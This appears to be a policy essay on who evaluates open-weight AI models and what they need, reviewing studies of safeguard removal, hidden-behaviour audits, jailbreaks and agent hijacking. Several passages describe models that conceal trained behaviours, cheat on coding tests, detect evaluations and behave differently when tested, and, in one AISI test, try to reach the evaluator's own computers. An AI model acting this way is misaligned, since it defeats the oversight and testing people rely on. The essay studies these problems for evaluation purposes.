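The safety gap is the difference in the product of a model's accuracy and compliance rate before and after someone removes its safeguards. Removing them hardly changed the models' knowledge but raised their compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the Llama model with one billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion.

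Suppose both those models complied with 5% of requests before modification and 95% after it. The smaller model's score would rise by 0.49, from 0.03 to 0.52, and the larger one's by 0.77, from 0.04 to 0.81. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both families. An evaluator who tested only the released versions would see two models that look about equally safe, and could easily conclude that the larger one adds no risk.

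The product is a rough measure because answering multiple-choice questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon, and a model may be worse at dangerous tasks than at the harmless questions used as a stand-in. Both families are also old. A later toolkit, *TamperBench* (2026), extends this kind of testing to 21 open-weight models and nine ways of modifying them.

These toolkits save an evaluator a lot of programming, but their users still need hardware and judgement. Dombrowski and colleagues could not modify the 405-billion-weight model with their toolkit on eight H100 chips, so they wrote separate software for it. Kimi K3 has almost seven times as many weights. Modification can also damage a model. After fine-tuning, the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. A beginner who modified a model clumsily might get useless answers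 to dangerous questions and wrongly report that the model lacked the knowledge.

### The same access with more and less skill

None of these experiments used beginners. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), offers indirect evidence, because its investigator was an AI agent that received the same kind of tool with and without help in using it. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

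With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then added a text completion tool, with which the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. An evaluator with the weights can always do this, while the company behind a closed chat service can prevent it. When the agent had to operate the tool itself, its success rate did not improve, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool. Next, the researchers supplied a helper program in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. The success rate rose to 58.0%.

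Text completion therefore added nothing for the unaided agent and 22.5 percentage points with the helper. The product model of scrutiny predicts this kind of result, unlike the additive model. The test is incomplete because the experiment had no closely matched helper for ordinary chat, and part of the improvement might have come from running more prompts. The improvement also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the success rate with the helper stayed above 80% even after the most thorough training in concealment. When a model had learned it from example conversations, the improvement was modest and largely disappeared after that training.

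Tools that used the models' internal activity helped less. On the easiest group of models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more thoroughly in concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. One tool pushed models towards honesty, but they then admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. With this tool, success fell to 22.3%. Neither the product model nor the additive model allows for the possibility that extra access makes an evaluator worse, but this seems a real danger for a beginner with a complicated tool and no experience of its false alarms.

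The agent also overlooked good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results directly into its code. A tool gave the agent a strong clue by showing internal activity related to the format of programming-competition problems, but the agent asked some general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the hard part is thinking of the right guess, since checking one is easy. A regulator's staff might have the same trouble, although they might also think of local problems that an AI agent would not.

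Small choices in test design cause problems for experts too. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies and found that organisations' safety results are hard to compare because they use different attack methods, numbers of attempts and scoring models. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

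Suppose a team asks two models the same 100 harmful questions, and one refuses 90 while the other refuses 94. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is about four points, so the second model's lead could easily be chance. A team without statistical training might recommend the second model to hospitals anyway.

AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, making it unsolvable. In attempting to cheat, the model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own computers, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage. A university running the same test on a shared server might not have received an alert.

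### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can give misleading results if the model recognises it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to suspect that it is being tested rather than used normally. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers work in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though this does not mean it was sure. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

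Like the closed model Claude Mythos 5.2, open-weight models recognise when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found this evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models had shown almost none a few months earlier and were now close to American models.

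A simple calculation shows why this weakens black-box testing. Imagine a model that behaves harmfully in 10% of real situations of a certain kind, but in only 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of the evaluator's prompts and never in real use, the evaluator will observe:

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

The true rate is more than seven times as high. Asking 20,000 questions instead of 2,000 would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

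The model's replies may not reveal the problem either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to become better at concealing their awareness.

However, suspicion does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Results moved substantially in one direction when the model was told the correct objective and in the opposite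 direction when it was told an incorrect one.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a much stronger response in a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment put the model in a situation that tempted it to cheat, then added one line to the prompt saying this was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% of attempts. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's.

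The bias can therefore be in either direction and change between versions of a model, which rules out a standard correction. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because OpenAI runs the service and has records of real use. No single organisation has such records for an open-weight model. A hospital that runs its own copy could compare the model's test answers with its own logs, if privacy law allows, but it would need someone who can judge whether the situations were comparable.

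Access to weights also lets an evaluator investigate whether a model can distinguish tests from real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B that could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. The probes also classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model can distinguish those evaluations from real use. An evaluator with the weights could check a new set of questions this way before relying on it. But the evaluator would have to know how far to trust the probe, since double negatives were enough to cause errors in the probes in the sandbagging game.

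Evaluation awareness probably matters least for the local questions that a small institution is best placed to write. If a model gives a worker the wrong notice period because it lacks information about the law, recognising the test won't correct the answer. A question copied from a worker's real message also looks less like a test than a request for help building a weapon does.

### AI agents and free tools in place of experts

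AI agents could supply some of the missing skill, since they can already write test questions and scoring programs. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to design a compact evaluation. Each had three hours, $100 for its own work and $100 for trial runs. The researchers then used the evaluations to rank up to 13 other models and compared the rankings with those from 14 established benchmarks.

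The best evaluation ranked about 75% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest possible score was 91%, because the benchmarks sometimes rank the same pair differently. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, designed one of the two best evaluations, so an institution would not need a closed model for this work. A much simpler method, drawing 120 public questions according to quotas that humans had set, got about 68%. On the same models, only four of the eight agents with complete results did better than this method.

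Several agents made mistakes that a beginner might not notice. Some evaluations cut models off before they finished answering. One ran out of money before it had tested all the models. In another, six of the 20 questions about office work carried almost all the weight in that part of the score. The evaluations were also much worse at reproducing actual scores than at ranking models, and a regulator that wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs the score. All 14 benchmarks measured general ability, so the study does not show how well an agent would design a safety test.

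Designing a safety test also involves deciding which dangers are worth testing for, and AI models seem weak at a similar kind of judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. I would not conclude much from such a small test, but I see no sign in it that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models improve at other things.

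An automated auditor also needs someone to give it context. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what the auditor elicits from a model can depend on that context.

Free software removes more of the routine work. AISI's Inspect toolkit connects to different models, runs questions and agent tasks, scores the answers and keeps detailed logs. In June 2026, AISI announced that it was also publishing parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. These tools can save a small team weeks of programming and make its results easier for others to check, but the team still has to choose the tests and interpret the scores.

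*AuditBench* describes a case in which a free tool's default settings worked poorly. Petri, an open-source auditing program, holds long conversations with a model and picks out the most worrying ones. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent the results of Petri's standard scenarios, its success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. Those scenarios mostly concern serious sabotage, but many of the hidden behaviours were different. The agent relied on Petri's results and explored less on its own. Someone who knew the subject could have written better scenarios.

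Remote services can remove much of the hardware barrier to studying a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers read and change their internal activity over the internet. Users don't need large amounts of hardware, but they have to trust the host and can study only the models it offers. The results are still difficult to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of their tools for studying internals too long and noisy for the agent, and had to develop several stages of filtering to make it usable.

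Nobody in these studies gave staff from a poorly resourced regulator, university or civil society group the same model as an expert team and compared what they found. The experiments therefore don't show how much of an expert's result such a group could reach with weights, an AI assistant and a few weeks of training. Finding out would be fairly cheap, because Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models, including smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B that would fit on a single rented chip. Researchers could give these to groups with different levels of access and training, and see which groups find the planted behaviours. They would first have to plant new behaviours, since the answers to the existing 14 are public.

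## Who has published safety evaluations of open-weight models

Without an experiment on low-capacity institutions, outsiders' publications are the best available evidence of what they do with open weights. Most of the detailed evaluations since January 2025 that are easy to find come from a few organisations in the United States and Europe, especially two government institutes. If availability leads to broad scrutiny, many kinds of institution in many countries should have tested the main releases by now.

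### Two government institutes

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working, such as an email. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

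CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but not of the American government, which wants other countries to buy American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and a presidential plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. A ministry in another country choosing between American and Chinese models would have good reason to want a second evaluation.

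CAISI next evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and published the results 36 days after the model's release. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in Spanish would have missed most of this. CAISI could also have missed a fault that appears only in a language it didn't test.

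CAISI went into more detail on GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has a cover date of 8 July, 22 days later, but it quotes a market valuation from 17 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose an 8-bit copy because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that neither compression nor a wrong setting was distorting the results.

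These are some of the capability scores, in per cent:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

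Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps secret. Contamination could explain why GLM-5.2 looks better on public questions, though all three models score close to the maximum on the science test, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, so a team that didn't know about the prompt would have underrated the model.

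The safety results were mixed. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The favourable findings are some evidence that CAISI's political assignment does not determine its results.

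CAISI reported results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, hijacking and refusals, where the developer, Z.ai, had reported none of its own. But CAISI did not fine-tune the model or test a copy with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse. Although it had chips, specialists and the weights on its own servers, it stopped at level 3, running a fixed copy. Assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires level 4.

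Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 suit somebody with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require ten years of experience in the field. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

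AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Combining the results from both kinds of test gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models from 2025. AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' abilities, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

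At the developers' advertised prices, the computing for one run through the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten runs with each model would cost about $472, which many universities could pay. But they do not have The Last Ones, which took experts to build, or people who can tell whether a model stalled because it didn't know how to proceed or because it lost track of its plan. AISI says it can't determine this from its own records of the runs.

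Estimates of how far open-weight models trail frontier models vary with the tasks tested. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across all the abilities it tested, whereas AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index from Epoch AI, an American research group. A regulator that quoted only one of these figures could mislead readers even if it quoted the figure correctly.

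### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were out

UK AISI and CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2's 24%. It achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that lets the intruder run any code, in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 on average.

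In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, which shows that it can do so but is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The network had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

The institutes evaluated the model while Moonshot hosted it, without using open weights. Because of how it was hosted, they ran only a selection of their tests, but they had results four days before the planned release, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

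Evaluators can get different scores for the same model on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own report a couple of weeks earlier. That difference is about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2. A small institution comparing scores from two evaluators could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real difference between models.

### Non-profits, companies and trackers

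SaferAI, a French non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks on offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious requests. The results probably differ because CAISI's 30 malicious requests stated a harmful purpose. When CAISI simply gave GLM-5.2 an attack to build, it refused nothing. Reading only one of the two evaluations would give someone a wrong idea of the model's safeguards.

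Private firms were faster. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported tests of GLM-5.2 by two American companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, nine days after its release. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the scores. Semgrep had models look for a website flaw that lets one user open another user's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, slightly ahead of two versions of Anthropic's coding agent (37% and 28%) and well behind Semgrep's own system (53% to 61%). On Graphistry's test, it solved 28 of 59 security challenges, while Graphistry's own software running Claude Opus solved 35. Both firms sell the products that outscored GLM-5.2. Their tests also measure how useful a model is to security staff, which is only indirect evidence about safety.

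Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Mozilla's repairs to security flaws in its Firefox browser into working attacks. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the model did this for six Firefox releases. The repairs become public before users receive the update, so a browser maker can respond by shortening that delay, whatever happens to the model.

The most thorough work on gpt-oss came from its developer, OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on practice break-ins for hacking. This level 4 evaluation tested what a skilled attacker could turn the downloaded model into. METR (2025), an American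 non-profit, reviewed the method using a draft and other information from OpenAI. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

Some safety evaluations that compare several developers' models also include open-weight ones. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* covers one of Alibaba's Qwen models and closed competitors. All the models that handle text and images did well on standard tests but became much less safe under deliberate attack. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that a new tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. If the tracker tested closed models with their developers' filters on, those filters may explain some of the difference.

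The clearest example of a safety evaluation of Meta's Llama models is the Safety Gap Toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues, but they tested models from 2024, not a new release.

### Who did the testing, and what they needed

The table lists these evaluations. The five levels run from rerunning public tests (1) to studying the model's internals (5). "Weights needed" means the test itself could not have been done with hosted access alone. Days are counted from the model's release to publication of the results.

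| Evaluator | Country and type | Model | Days after release | Level | Weights needed? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US, government | DeepSeek R1 to V3.1 | About 250 (R1), 40 (V3.1) | 2 or 3 | No | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak than US models |
| CAISI | US, government | Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 | 2 or 3 | No | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in other languages |
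| CAISI, in Digital Watch | US, government | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Under 60 | 3 | No | About eight months behind US models |
| CAISI | US, government | GLM-5.2 | 22 | 3 | No | Never refused to build attacks |
| AISI | UK, government | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31 (GLM-5.2) | 2 | No | Four to seven months behind on hacking |
| UK AISI / CAISI | UK and US, government | Kimi K3 | 7, before the weights | 2 | No | Took over a simulated network once in ten runs |
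| SaferAI, in The Next Web | France, non-profit | GLM-5.2 | Not reported | 1 or 2 | No | Refused no hacking or biology tasks |
| Semgrep, in eWeek | US, company | GLM-5.2 | 9 or fewer | 2 | No | Slightly ahead of a closed rival at finding a web flaw |
| Graphistry, in eWeek | US, company | GLM-5.2 | 9 or fewer | 2 | No | Solved 28 of 59 security challenges |
| Epoch AI | US, research group | GLM-5.3 | About 60 | 2 | No | Turned Firefox repairs into attacks |
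| METR | US, non-profit | gpt-oss | 79 | Review of level 4 work | Yes, by OpenAI | Reviewed OpenAI's worst-case method |
| *A Safety Report* | Not reported | Qwen3-VL | About 110 | 1 or 2 | No | Much less safe under attack |
| Tracker, in Whitehead | Not reported | Leading models | Varies | Not reported | Not reported | Open-weight models worst as agents |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | US, non-profit | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 | About 300 or more | 4 | Yes | Compliance with dangerous requests rose to as much as 95% |

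Twelve of the 14 evaluations come from organisations in the United States, Britain or France, and the country of the other two is not known. Two government institutes published six of the evaluations. No regulator, university or civil society group from a poorer country appears among the publishers.

Only two of the evaluations needed access to weights. In one, the developer did the fine-tuning. In the other, outsiders altered models that were about a year old to see how unsafe they could become. Academic researchers do much more of this work, such as TamperBench, but they mostly study methods of attack and defence, and seldom judge whether a model that people have just started to use is safe.

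The list is a sample from English-language sources, and it over-represents organisations with press offices. It could easily be missing an assessment that a Brazilian consumer agency published in Portuguese, or a chapter in a Kenyan master's thesis. If ten such evaluations existed and each had a one in ten chance of turning up in a search like this, the search would still find none of them 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The absence of poorer countries from the table is therefore weak evidence that nobody there is testing, and better evidence that their results don't reach the people who follow this debate in English.

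Unpublished testing also distorts the count. AISI tested open-weight models internally throughout 2025 but did not publish an analysis of the gap until July 2026. Banks and armed forces presumably also test models without disclosing it. This testing protects the institutions that do it, but it doesn't help a ministry that has no evaluators of its own and can't see the results.

### Research that needs the weights

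*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified 258 papers that used an open-weight language model in a way that required its weights, such as custom fine-tuning or examining its internals. The count comes from reading the most cited papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight model families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

Of these papers, 65% had an author at an American organisation and 38% had one at a Chinese organisation. Since 12% had both, the share with at least one author in either country is:

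65% + 38% − 12% = 91%

Britain and Canada came next, with 6% each, followed by Singapore with 5%. Universities took part in 87% of the papers and companies in half. The universities' high share supports one part of the case for open weights, because universities can rarely afford to train such models, though those that benefit seem to be mostly in two countries.

The figures cover all kinds of research, and safety work could be distributed differently. Choosing the most cited papers, mostly in English, also favours established groups. Still, the overwhelming majority of the influential work came from the two countries with the largest AI industries, even though open downloads were equally available to researchers everywhere. The product model of scrutiny would predict a similar pattern, but so would the simpler explanation that these countries produce most AI research of any kind.

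Miller and colleagues also read 137 papers that used closed models. Nearly all of the researchers only prompted the models, which is level 1 or 2 work.

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared database with results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, so plenty of people evidently run tests. Before the project, their results were scattered across leaderboards, papers and blog posts in incompatible formats, and different software could give different scores on nominally the same test. The totals count models and benchmarks, not evaluators or their countries, so they do not show how widely the work is spread. They also do not show how much of the testing concerns safety, because they include mathematics benchmarks as well as hijacking ones.

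### How much developers leave to outsiders

Outsiders would have less to do if developers tested their open-weight models thoroughly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined whether developers do so in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for RAND, an American research institute. They argue that common evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks that arise once people can download the weights. They proposed four practices to cover those risks and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, while most met none.

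Stephen Casper co-wrote both this study and the earlier review of ten model families, so the two counts share some assumptions about what good testing looks like. A developer could object that it never agreed to these criteria. That objection has some merit, since *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. But anyone who has to decide whether a model is safe still has just as much work to do without a standard.

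Thirty-seven families in 16 months is more than two a month. CAISI, which is backed by a national government, has five evaluations in the table over about ten months, one of them shared with AISI. At this pace, specialists would leave most families without an independent evaluation, even if the table misses a few. An institution that relies on them could use only the few models they choose, which tend to be the most capable and are unlikely to include a small Qwen derivative running in a rural clinic.

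Some developers have started to test and publish more. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, whereas it had published none for GLM-5.2. Two weeks is short, but outsiders had some scores to check from the start.

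### The exemption from American government review

The American government may have narrowed its scrutiny of open-weight models. In August 2026 the Trump administration announced a voluntary process for reviewing new frontier models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported on 5 August that open-weight models made by American companies were exempt. The Next Web reported that the process did not yet cover open models.

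The White House has not published the framework, as *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) confirmed on 18 August. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reported exemption against an official text or easily tell whether the administration has changed it since. It is safest to treat the exemption as the position reported in August, not as settled policy in December.

If the exemption stands, a foreign regulator could find a careful American government report on GLM-5.2 and nothing comparable on an open-weight model from an American company. CAISI publishes detailed reports on Chinese open-weight models because the president's plan calls for them, but gpt-oss appeared in its DeepSeek evaluation only as an American reference model. Both models' weights would be public, so the gap would come from the US government's choice of which evaluations to fund.

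### What the weights made possible

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is a strong example of how open weights can help outside scrutiny. PortBench and several of CAISI's safety tests are secret. If GLM-5.2 had been available only through Z.ai's service, CAISI, an American government agency, would have had to send those tests, including sensitive biology questions, to a company in Beijing. It would probably have refused, and then perhaps nobody outside Z.ai would have shown that the company's coding claims looked weaker on questions its model could not have seen. The tests used only the model's inputs and outputs, but CAISI needed the weights because it didn't trust Z.ai.

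Closed models can also be hard to measure because of their safeguards. SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, but it had no such trouble with GLM-5.2. Refusals make a closed model safer for most users, but they also leave the evaluator unsure what the model could do for someone who got around them. CAISI avoided much of this problem because it could test American models with some of their safeguards switched off. A small non-profit or a university in Dhaka is unlikely to get that access.

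Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Commercial American models refused to examine some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese open-weight model to help analyse the attack. The staff were investigating the attack rather than evaluating the model they used, but evaluators who study attacks run into the same refusals. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics studying offensive abilities find it much harder to get. Open models give these academics another option.

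Open weights have therefore let outsiders run tests that a closed developer might have seen, blocked or refused to allow. Showing that anyone acted on the results is harder. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights and reported more about that model's hacking ability within weeks of the outside tests of GLM-5.2, possibly in response to them. But the company's stated reason was that the new model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai might have done the same if nobody had tested GLM-5.2.

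## Interviews, surveys and case reports from institutions with few resources

Published evaluations show who finished testing a model, but not who gave up or what got in the way. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's February 2026 policy brief for the Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings technology companies together with universities and civil society groups.

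The interviewees worked for civil society groups, universities and firms that sell AI assurance (assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and reporting the result to others). Dias does not explain how she chose them or what she asked. She gives no counts, only phrases such as "many interviewees". She combined the interviews with published research and her own reasoning, so some of the obstacles she lists did not come from practitioners.

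| Obstacle | What the brief reports | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips are scarce locally and expensive to rent | Many interviewees, and published figures |
| Skills | Specialists are rare, and certification bodies lack staff and money | Published research, and one interviewee on certification bodies |
| Time | Adapting a test can take several months or more | The example of an Indian bias test |
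| Brain drain | Skilled people leave for better-paid jobs abroad | A think tank's report |
| Legal mandate | Few developing countries require AI testing, so mainly companies with foreign clients do it | Published research, and one interviewee on who does the testing |
| Data law | Strict privacy rules make it hard to use local data in tests | Several interviewees |
| Diplomatic backlash | Governments may avoid rules that would anger a powerful country | Dias's own reasoning |

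The interviews give the clearest evidence for a shortage of compute. But institutions can easily notice a shortage of chips and describe it in a grant application, while a shortage of skill is harder for them to see. Cohen and Levinthal argued that an organisation needs some expertise before it can recognise what it lacks. If they were right, interviewees will tend to overstate the shortage of compute and understate the shortage of skill.

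Dias bases her point about diplomacy on the European Union's AI Act, which places obligations on foreign companies. The American government responded with threats of tariffs, and a country that depends on foreign aid would find such pressure harder to resist. This could make a regulator hesitate to use its legal powers against a large developer. Dias gives no example of a government that dropped a testing rule because of such pressure.

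She interviewed only people who already work in the field, so her sample would not have included a ministry that downloaded a model, couldn't get it running and moved on.

### Government budgets

Dias also compares public budgets. She puts initial funding for AI trust and safety at about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. The AI safety institutes' budgets are $82 million in the United States, $65 million in Britain, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada.

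She describes the last four as 2025 allocations, but according to her endnotes, the American figure comes from a budget submission, which is a request to Congress, and the other three come from a paper published in October 2024. The figures may also cover different periods. Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year.

Even allowing for these problems, the gap between India and the United States or Britain is wide. But India's $2 million would pay for about 93 of the two-week rentals of 32 H100 chips priced earlier, so a government with that budget can afford to run the largest open-weight models, at least occasionally. A permanent team that knows what to test is harder to pay for. Universities and civil society groups usually have far less than $2 million, so the chips may be a barrier for them too.

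### What the Zindi figures measure

The best-known figures on computing power in Africa come from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a blog post for the United Nations Development Programme. The post reports an analysis of computing use among 11,000 members of Zindi, a data science network, though people often cite it as a survey.

Some of the 95% with no graphics chips at work and no paid cloud access still had the use of a chip through Google Colab, a free service. A free chip can't run Kimi K3, but it can run a small open-weight model, and most of the groups described below tested small models. The post's title also generalizes the result from one network to the whole continent.

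The post's prices look too high. Tsado and Lee write that $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, which is roughly $17 an hour. In another example, $5,000 a month buys five hours a day, or $33 an hour. The newer H100 rents for $2 to $2.50 an hour, so $1,000 a month would buy 13 to 17 hours a day. They may have had an eight-chip machine in mind, for which $17 an hour would be about right. For anyone who needs only one chip, money is less of a limit than the post suggests.

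They also estimate that $1 million from a donor would support ten startups for two years if spent on cloud credits, or fifteen for at least five years, with twice the daily use, if spent on chips installed in Africa. Tsado co-founded an organisation that promotes the second approach, so these estimates need an independent check. Separately from the estimates, they argue that people who only use cloud credits never learn to install and maintain a cluster of chips. Similarly, the Chinese steel plants that received machines without training failed to develop the next technique.

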